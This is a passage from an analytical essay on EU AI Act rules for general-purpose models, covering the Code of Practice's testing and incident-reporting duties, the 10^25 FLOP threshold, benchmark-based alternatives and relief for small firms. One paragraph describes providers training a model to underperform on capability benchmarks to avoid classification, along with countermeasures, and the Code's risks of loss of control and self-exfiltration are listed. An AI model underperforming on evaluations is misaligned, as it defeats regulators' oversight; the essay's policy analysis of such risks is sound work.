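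In the recitals, signatories recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A simple test is therefore enough for a model that plainly lacks biological knowledge, but a mixed result calls for better tests. This sensibly reconciles proportionality with precaution, because doubt leads first to more testing, and to burdensome restrictions only if the tests find something.

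The recital on the precautionary principle is weaker than its name suggests. It states that the principle is important where the science is incomplete, but its only specific instruction is to consider trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. It does not require a laboratory to withhold a model whose danger remains uncertain.

Both the laboratory's own staff and outside evaluators must normally test the model. The laboratory can do without outside evaluators if it finds no one qualified after a genuine search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty. After release, it must give other independent evaluators free access to the model for research on the risks. It may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

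These requirements for outside evaluators do not apply to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a new version that has improved only at translation could be exempt for biological risk, while one that has also become better at hacking would need a full evaluation for cyber offence.

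This saves work where another evaluation would probably find nothing new. But the reference model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An absence of known problems is weaker evidence than a good test, particularly for a danger as rare as an engineered epidemic.

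After a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

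The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion. Deadlines are generally shorter for more severe incidents, but if a novice used the model to start an epidemic, the company would have ten days to report, however many people had died, unless the epidemic also disrupted critical infrastructure. The general commitment to report without undue delay should make a responsible company act sooner, but a less responsible one could use the deadline in the table as an excuse to wait.

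### From six listed risks to four

The Code's first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general purpose AI*. The second draft listed five, as Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* reports. It no longer listed automated research separately and narrowed the discrimination entry to illegal discrimination. It put other harms to rights, such as breaches of privacy, in a second list of risks that providers only had to consider. The third draft removed discrimination from the main list too.

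| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Covered under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed if illegal | Optional | Assessed if the provider finds it systemic |

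The final Code still partly covers automated AI research. Its definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models, and its appendix lists the ability to automate research as a possible source of any systemic risk. The appendix also lists discriminatory bias as a possible source, but none of the four mandatory risks is about discrimination.

The final list covers mainly catastrophic risks, which would include an engineered pandemic, a long failure of the power grid and an irreversible loss of control. Harmful manipulation is a less obvious fit, since it covers threats to elections and fundamental rights that may be very serious without killing anyone. It also seems hard to assess. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories made harmful manipulation a topic of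 its third meeting.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Critics objected to the choice of risks from the beginning. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to weigh probability and severity more explicitly for theoretical risks that might be catastrophic. It also wanted a broader entry on discrimination because there was already evidence of serious bias in general-purpose models, and it thought the term "large-scale" was unnecessary.

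Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models, also responded to the first draft. Its *EU AI Act* warned that work on the listed dangers could leave too few resources for risks with better evidence behind them. It also doubted that testing a model outside the context of its use would handle those risks properly. The company still objected to the list when it commented on the third draft.

By then, critics complained that assessing risks to rights had become optional. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT explains that the drafters had tied the main list to high-impact capabilities, which excluded harms that did not come from whatever made the newest models better than older ones. In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) warned that outside evaluators would likely look only at the risks the provider had identified, and that companies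 building on the model might get no information about the others. The groups also argued that the Code would be a poor basis for future standards.

A constitutional objection is that appointed experts should not use a voluntary code to narrow a law that Parliament and the Council agreed. Recital 110 of the Act mentions discrimination in the same passage as weapons and loss of control, so the critics had some reason to expect discrimination on the Code's list of risks.

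The drafters partly answered these complaints in the final version. Measure 2.1 requires every signatory to list possible systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. The list must draw on five types of risk in Appendix 1, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples that providers must draw on cover non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, notes that harms to democratic processes are also included. A provider must describe in its Model Report how it compiled the list, so it can't simply ignore these additional risks.

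A provider that must consider a risk need not always treat it as systemic. After compiling the list, the provider keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition, and the appendix treats specificity to high-impact capabilities as essential. If its model is no more biased against women's CVs than older models are, the provider can therefore conclude that the bias is not a systemic risk and assess it no further. It could not exclude biological weapons this way, because the specified risks stay on the list regardless of the provider's judgment.

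Hacker and colleagues describe the large-scale production of non-consensual intimate images by xAI's Grok on X as a nearly perfect example of systemic risk, caused by connecting a model to a large platform. Appendix 1 mentions such images, and xAI has signed the chapter. Yet xAI could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities because much weaker models can also produce these images, even though the harm to the people pictured would be the same.

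Providers must therefore consider fundamental rights, as defenders of the final Code say, but the critics are probably right that many of these harms will get little attention. The drafters could do little about this because the specificity requirement comes from the Act. They could have listed large-scale discrimination anyway, as they did in the second draft, but a provider might then have argued that the Code went beyond the law.

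The four risks are still a reasonable priority for this chapter. Its expensive methods, such as uplift studies and protection against theft, suit rare and severe dangers much better than biased hiring, which a company can study with ordinary records. The gap is elsewhere in the Act, which requires the maker of a CV screener to look for bias that perhaps only the model's provider can correct, though that provider may have no duty to look for it.

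### Who decides what is acceptable

The chapter requires a signatory to assess the four specified risks but lets the signatory decide how much of each risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires it to justify its criteria, without setting a maximum probability of a catastrophe or a level of capability at which release must stop.

Suppose laboratory A will release a model only if a novice using it has at most a one in 10,000 chance of making a biological weapon, while laboratory B accepts one in 100. At those limits, if 1,000 novices tried with each model, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 with A's model and 10 with B's. Both laboratories could write a framework, run excellent tests and report the results honestly, and the Code contains no number that the AI Office could use to show that B's limit was too high.

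The requirement that at least one tier remain unreached does not solve this. It gives the laboratory a warning level, but a model that reaches the highest tier does not automatically have to stay off the market. The laboratory can define a further tier and argue that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It can also revise its framework, as long as it records what changed and why.

The Code puts some limits on this freedom. Criteria must be appropriate, include a safety margin, and ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Methods for estimating risk must be at least state of the art, so a laboratory can't choose a weak test to get a reassuring result. Because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, the AI Office could also tell laboratory B that its limit fails the duty in Article 55 to reduce systemic risks.

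These restrictions mostly concern how carefully a provider reaches its decision. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and governance that goes beyond best practice. A provider can therefore fall behind its competitors or the research. But if the whole industry accepts too much risk, better methods will only measure that risk more accurately. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier scholars who warned of "risk theatre", in which such duties appear to give strong control while the scope of the risks stays uncertain.

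There are good reasons for letting developers set the criteria at first. Estimates of biological risk are much less reliable than failure rates in aviation, and a legal limit of one in 10,000 would mean little if two competent teams could estimate the same model's risk at one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. The developer also knows its model best, and a flexible rule lets it revise the criteria after new tests without waiting for the Commission to amend a regulation.

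This is a better argument for letting developers choose the tests than for letting them choose the acceptable level of danger. How much risk of mass death the public should bear is not an engineering question, and developers have a financial interest in the answer. They must explain in their frameworks whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but they can comply by writing that no outsiders do.

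The AI Office could recommend a common limit without stating it as a probability. It could, for example, advise that a model which can guide a novice through the whole process of making a biological weapon should not be available for download, however the developer defines its tiers. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, so the Office might be able to do this without redrafting the Code. A developer that disagreed could still try to show that it had reduced the risk by other means.

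## 2025–2026: Does the compute threshold still find the dangerous models?

The tests and safeguards in the Code apply only to models in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can add a model by designation, but most models are classified by whether their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold may include models that pose no unusual danger, so their providers pay for tests that find little, and it may miss dangerous models that nobody is then required to check.

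### How many models exceed it

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list of models above the compute threshold. It contains 33 models that Epoch estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 did too. The list dates from mid-2025, and in late 2026 it included no models released in 2026.

Carey's figure of around 25 was similar, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave about 30 for April 2025. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported only 12 in April 2026 and attributed the number to Epoch. But it also described Epoch's database as cumulative, and if so, the count should not have fallen from 33 to 12 within a year. The lower number may come from a narrower filter, and Epoch's own list is the better source.

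Even that list is partly guesswork. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a company publishes too little about how it trained a model, Epoch often estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold.

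Providers know their own compute figures, so they can still comply, but it is hard for outsiders to notice a provider that should have notified the Commission and didn't. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the threshold relies on numbers that developers report themselves.

Several models on the list do not seem to belong in a class meant for the most dangerous ones. One is Inflection-2, which a start-up released in 2023 and trained with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

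GPT-4, from March 2023, is therefore in the same class as the best models of late 2026. The gap in compute between them is hard to estimate because there are no reliable public figures for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the compute of the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year. If that growth continued after xAI trained Grok-3 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run by autumn 2026 would use several hundred times the threshold compute. This is an extrapolation and may be wrong for any actual model.

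### What a threshold of 10^26 would release

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The effect on some well-known models, using Epoch's estimates, would be as follows.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
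| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Epoch thinks the figure for Claude Opus 4 could be as low as 5 × 10^25, so that model might also fall below a 10^26 threshold. Raising the threshold to that level would remove both Mistral models on the list from the class, which helps to explain why a higher threshold appeals to the French government.

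Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because the AI Office can examine only a limited number. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered fewer models than that range, but not for long. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, compared with 165 above 10^25. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore delays the increase by about a year and a half, the time the largest training runs take to grow tenfold at Epoch's rate.

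For this reason, Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If Grok-3 were the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, would stay above it with an estimated 5.0 × 10^25, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much better model from 2025, would fall below it with 3.4 × 10^25. A company's duties would also depend on how much compute its competitors had used, which fits poorly with the law's aim of providing legal certainty.

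The number of models that the AI Office can handle is a legitimate concern, but it relates to the regulator's capacity rather than to how dangerous the models are. Erben and colleagues also give a reason for raising the threshold that does relate to danger, which is that society may adapt. Once hospitals and power companies have defences against what a model can do, the same model poses less risk. This depends on whether anyone has built those defences, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

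### Capable models below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Estimates of the improvement are very uncertain, ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, even a 3-fold yearly improvement would reduce the compute needed for the same ability to about 7 × 10^24 after one year, already below the threshold, and to about 8 × 10^23 after three. At 60-fold, it would be 3.5 × 10^23 after one year.

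Erben and colleagues note that the leading companies have so far mostly used these savings to build larger models. The threshold therefore still covers the frontier, but it won't keep covering every model at a given level of ability. The first model skilled enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen will probably be trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, while later models with the same skill may be trained with far less than 10^25.

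Distillation has a similar effect, because the small model acquires much of what the larger one learned and its own training run can use little compute. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below the threshold because of their size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that such models can increasingly run on private hardware, where filters on the developer's servers do not affect them.

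Compute also matters after training. A "reasoning" model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it generally does better when it can write more of them. A user can also have a model try the same problem many times. If a model has a 5% chance of writing a working attack on a computer system at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Repeated attempts help with hacking because a program can quickly test whether an attack succeeded. They help much less with a pathogen, where every test may take weeks in a laboratory.

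The threshold does not count the compute used to run a model. Among laws with compute thresholds, *Beyond Training* (2026) found none that attaches duties to run-time compute. The same paper cites research on four ways to get a frontier-level model under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at run time. The Commission's rules for adding up training compute cover some of the reuse, but not the run-time compute.

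*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that includes run-time compute, but it is not obvious how to count it. Total run-time compute would mostly reflect popularity, so a homework assistant with millions of users would look more dangerous than a hacking tool with ten. Compute per answer would be more informative, but users can often set it, and nobody knows before release what they will choose. It seems better to test models with as much run-time compute as a serious attacker could afford. The Code moves toward this by requiring evaluators to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, but only for models already in the systemic-risk class.

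### ESM3, the protein model

A lower threshold would not cover a dangerous model that the Act does not treat as general-purpose. The best-known candidate is ESM3, a protein model built by EvolutionaryScale. Given partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function, ESM3 fills in the rest, so it can design proteins that do not exist in nature. This is useful for developing vaccines and other medicines.

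In May 2026, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argued in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the duties for systemic-risk models should apply to ESM3. They focused on its smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, because anyone can download it. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its own servers, with safety filters.

They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. For illustration, an attacker with a 50% chance of succeeding at each step would have about a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If a tool raised the chance at four of the steps to 75%, the overall chance would be about 4%, roughly five times as high.

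The real probabilities are unknown. Qureshi and colleagues say their ratings are subjective and that they did not test them empirically. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the risk in practice. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and the skill to use them, and ESM3 provides none of these. There is a good case for requiring someone to assess the model even though there is little evidence that it is dangerous.

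#### Is ESM3 general-purpose?

The Act requires a general-purpose model to display significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The protein model ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and label functions, and it has more than the billion parameters that one recital treats as a sign of generality. Annex XIII, which lists the factors for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind.

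The arguments that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model are stronger. Every task on its list is about proteins. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, on the ground that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across subjects. They also exclude weather models, which are similarly specialized. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this does not show that ESM3 qualifies, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and the mention would fit a chatbot that can also read DNA.

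*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* offers another test, which measures generality across four broad mental abilities, including comprehension and quantitative and logical reasoning, and combines the results into a single score. ESM3 would presumably do badly on most of them, since it cannot read a question. It is versatile within one field, but calling it general-purpose would stretch the term so far that a good weather model might also qualify.

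The compute figures make the case harder still. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives a much lower number:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The same calculation gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the higher figure probably belongs to that version. The downloadable version would then be well below 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the guidelines normally start to treat a model as general-purpose. The American order's threshold for biological models was also 10^23, so it would have covered the largest version but not the downloadable one.

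Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. This would be quick, but EvolutionaryScale could argue in court that the Act itself does not cover its model, and it might well win. Qureshi and colleagues also mention amending the Act to allow designation of models that are not general-purpose, and putting rules for biological models into other laws, such as the proposed European Biotech Act. Those routes are slower but sounder. A biosecurity law could define the dangerous abilities directly, without requiring a protein model to be classed as general-purpose.

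### A score built from benchmarks

In another Joint Research Centre study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose measuring capability directly by combining several benchmark results into one number. Models that do well in mathematics usually do well in science and programming too, so a single number can capture much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

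They find the weights with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. They start with the scores of more than 30 models on each benchmark and rescale them so that easy and hard benchmarks are comparable. They then find the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This combination, the first principal component, is their measure of general capability. With four benchmarks, the regulator would multiply each result, a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight in the table, add up the products and subtract 5.25.

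| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The regulator then chooses a reference model on the border of the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example. Suppose a company distils a small model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it gets 75%, 60%, 70% and 90% on the four benchmarks. Its score is about 2.05, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities even though its training compute is half the threshold.

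Even a small company could afford the testing. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and there is a similar cut-off after the next two benchmarks. As a guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

A provider might want its model to score badly, and could train it to fail or run the tests carelessly. To guard against this, Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on hidden test questions, whistleblowers, and the provider's concern for its reputation, since customers also look at these scores. If the regulator got a better result with the same methods, that result would count.

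#### When the benchmarks become too easy

The bigger difficulty is saturation, which happens when the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose dropping a benchmark once the top three models are within a percentage point of the maximum score. They suspected that HumanEval had reached this stage by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro was close.

On the formula, a model that gets 98% on every benchmark scores 4.70, one that gets 99% scores 4.80, and a perfect model would score 4.90. The gap between the first two may come only from errors in the official answers, yet the 99% model could be far better at work that the benchmarks don't test, such as running a long cyberattack. The score therefore stops distinguishing between the best models, which is a problem because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them.

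Saturation would matter much less if the reference model stayed the same. A test that every frontier model passes can still show whether a small model is as good as GPT-4o. The Act requires new, harder benchmarks because its definition keeps moving. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. But each new set of benchmarks brings new weights, so a score from January would not be comparable with one from July unless someone retested the older models. A provider planning a model a year ahead could not know what score would put it in the systemic-risk class.

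The score also measures general ability, not danger. It would probably be better than compute for identifying distilled models that could help an attacker, but it would miss ESM3, which cannot answer MMLU-Pro questions.

### Counting users

A third study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), looks instead at reach, defined as the number of people who interact with a model directly. The measure is meant to capture risks such as bias, which grow with use even if the model is nowhere near the frontier. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report their user numbers every month, but those with only a few thousand users would be exempt.

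This would help address the concerns about fundamental rights and public debate that the Code mostly leaves to the provider's judgement. If 50 million people get their news summaries from one mediocre model, its slant matters more than the slant of a much more capable model with a thousand users.

Direct interaction is a poor measure of some of these harms, though. If 100 employers each have five recruiters who use the same CV-screening model, it has 500 users but may screen hundreds of thousands of applicants who never use it. Nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run themselves. The legal basis is also doubtful, since Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 as making high-impact capabilities essential to systemic risk.

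A model's number of users is a weak guide to its catastrophic risk. More users make it more likely that one of them wants to build a weapon, but a model with very few users is still dangerous if one of them does.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The three measures become available at different times, and this is the main reason to keep compute.

| Measure | When it is known | Concern it serves best |
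|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Early warning of models likely to be at the frontier |
| Benchmark score | After training | Finding capable models, however their developers made them |
| Reach | After release | Bias and misinformation spread by wide use |

An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), makes the standard defence. It argues that compute is currently the most suitable way to pick out general-purpose models for further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and a regulator can learn it early. Outsiders can also verify it in principle. For example, a cloud company knows roughly how much computing a customer bought without seeing the model.

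Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, add that companies using more compute tend to have more money, so the duties fall on companies that can pay for them. They also concede that the link between compute and capability has weakened. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning, a share they say they would not have expected a year earlier. In their data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute tend to predict text better, but compute does not reliably predict how well a model does at a particular task, so it may not show whether a model can help make a toxin.

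Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object on principle to the compute threshold because it is not technologically neutral. A neutral law regulates what a product does and leaves the technique open. A limit on exhaust fumes is neutral, for instance, while a limit on engine size favours small engines even if they are dirty. A compute threshold similarly favours distillation and small specialised models, whatever their risks. Meyers and colleagues doubt that compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk, and they want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, although the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

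The objection is correct but limited, and the paper's main remedy is better sharing of information between companies after release. This would help with recurring faults such as bias in hiring software, but it would come too late for an engineered pandemic. Meyers and colleagues do point out that a provider whose model is below the threshold has no duty to monitor it or report serious incidents after release. This is a real gap, because if the threshold misses a dangerous model, the Act gives the provider no later occasion to correct the mistake.

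Heim and Koessler's defence of compute is convincing when the threshold is used as a filter to select models for a closer look. It is less convincing for the Act, under which the provider of a model above the threshold takes on the full set of duties straight away unless it rebuts the presumption. A cheap, inaccurate filter is fine if the next step is a cheap, more accurate test, but it is harder to defend if the next step is an expensive programme of evaluations and security measures, even with the Code's lighter options for safer models.

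The two measures would work well together. Crossing 10^25 FLOP could oblige a provider to notify the Commission and run a few benchmarks, and the remaining duties could depend on the results. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but similarly proposes giving providers the option of a test based on capabilities. Using both measures would spare the makers of old or mediocre models most of the work. It would still miss capable models below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would also have to test some of those and designate them where necessary.

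### The dispute over updating the threshold

By July 2025, before the duties for models had started to apply, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that they wanted to ease the burden on companies in their own countries. Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the Code, and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Act already has such a procedure, so they presumably wanted one easier to use.

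The two camps could agree on a new threshold for different reasons. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would benefit a European company with a model at 3 × 10^25, whether or not the model is dangerous. Rebuttal would help the company only if it could show that the model is not especially capable. For catastrophic risk, a better rebuttal procedure is the safer concession, because a provider would have to examine what its model can do before the model could leave the class.

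The Commission told member states that it would brief them on its plans at a meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law that became the Omnibus. In October, Erben and colleagues recommended a compute threshold of 10^26 in a Joint Research Centre study, but the Centre's studies do not represent the Commission's position.

In February 2026, the legal news service MLex saw an internal note listing the Commission's priorities for the year. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), they included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission had "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. If the aim is to find dangerous models, the criteria should have had priority, because a higher threshold would leave more models below it and the Commission would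 need good criteria to decide which of those to designate.

Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Omnibus neither suspended nor delayed the duties for general-purpose models, and the amendments it describes do not include a new threshold.

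*Beyond Training* still gave 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force in September 2026, and no delegated act changing it appears to have followed. For now, the delay means some companies have to test models that are probably harmless. If the Commission moves to 10^26 before settling how to designate models below that level, a company could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the estimate for GPT-4, without having to test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

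## 2024–2026: Lighter and later duties for small firms, open-source models and high-risk systems

The compute threshold applies regardless of who trained a model or how they release it, but since 2024 other parts of the Act have given lighter duties to small firms and to developers who publish their models openly. In 2026 the Omnibus extended some of this relief to larger firms and gave every provider of a high-risk system more time to comply.

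### Relief for small firms

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Small mid-caps have up to 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to wired-gov's *EU simplification agenda*. Most of the relief concerns high-risk systems.

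| Relief | Who had it in 2024 | Who has it under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| A short form for the technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| A simpler quality management system | Microenterprises | SMEs |
| Priority in regulatory sandboxes | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps in the AI Office's own sandbox |
| Reduced fees for outside checks before sale | SMEs | SMEs |
| The lower of two ceilings on fines | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned practices |

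A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The Omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to have one running, a year longer than the original Act did. Priority access is therefore of little use in countries that have not opened one yet.

The stated reason for these changes is that smaller firms have limited capacity to comply. In slides presenting its proposal, the European Commission wrote that compliance is very expensive for small businesses with limited legal resources. The final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), adds that small mid-caps have similar administrative problems and that a growing firm should not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises.

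The relief mostly reduces paperwork. A twelve-person company that makes a CV screener still has to check for bias and let recruiters override the software, but it can describe what it did on a shorter form. Under Article 63 it can also simplify some parts of its quality management system, and Commission guidelines are to specify which ones. This partly answers the 2021 complaint that a quality management system could cost a start-up hundreds of thousands of euros. An SME with partner or linked enterprises does not qualify, so a large company cannot get the relief by putting its hiring software in a tiny subsidiary.

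Small firms face much lower maximum fines than large ones. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for SMEs, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains. If the CV screener's maker has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the Omnibus cuts the maximum from €15 million to €3 million. Read literally, the rule sets the maximum at zero for a start-up with no sales. A €15 million fine would certainly close such a company, but without any fine to deter it, authorities would have to rely on their power to take the product off the market.

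#### Small firms with general-purpose models

Relief for developers of general-purpose models is vaguer. Recital 109 calls for duties proportionate to the type of provider, with simpler ways for SMEs to comply without excessive cost. It also exempts people who develop models for non-professional purposes or scientific research. The Code suggests that small signatories might be exempt from some reporting, and lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

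Article 51 does not mention the provider's size when it defines the systemic-risk class, so a thirty-person laboratory that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft, just as Google would. Small developers do not get the lower ceiling on fines either. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text after the Omnibus, sets the maximum at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with a turnover of €5 million, the €15 million maximum would be three years' sales, although the Commission must take proportionality into account when it sets the fine.

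This seems right for models that could contribute to a catastrophe, partly because the EU's size classes are a poor measure of what an AI laboratory can afford. A laboratory with 60 researchers, no product and €500 million from investors can count as an SME, because it has to stay below only one of the two financial limits and its turnover is zero. It would lose that status if a large company owned enough of it. Training an advanced model takes a lot of money but not many people, and a laboratory with enough money for the chips can generally afford the tests as well.

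### When size and danger point in opposite directions

A small company might find a cheap way to train a very capable model, while a large company still sells a model from 2023 that many newer, smaller models outperform.

| | Small firm, dangerous model | Large firm, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 20,000 |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| What the model adds to existing risks | It can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Nothing |
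| Duties scaled to danger | Heavy | Light |
| Duties scaled to capacity | Light | Heavy |
| Duties under the Act | Light, unless the Commission designates the model | Heavy, unless the firm rebuts the presumption |

In this example the Act gives the same result as a rule based on capacity, because companies that exceed a compute threshold tend to be rich. If the small firm had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Act would have imposed the heavy duties on it too, because of the danger and despite the firm's size.

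The high-risk tier has a similar problem. A twelve-person company whose software controls a region's water supply gets the short form and the simpler quality system, while a multinational whose software marks exams at one small college has to produce the full file. The Omnibus tries to address this by requiring the same "degree of rigour" and level of protection from firms of every size. But a quality system exists to catch mistakes that individual engineers miss, and a mistake in the water software is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. It would have been better to withhold this relief from the few high-risk systems whose failure could hurt very large numbers of people.

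### What open-source developers are spared

The recitals justify lighter duties for open-source AI by its contribution to research, innovation and economic growth. Three provisions give the relief:

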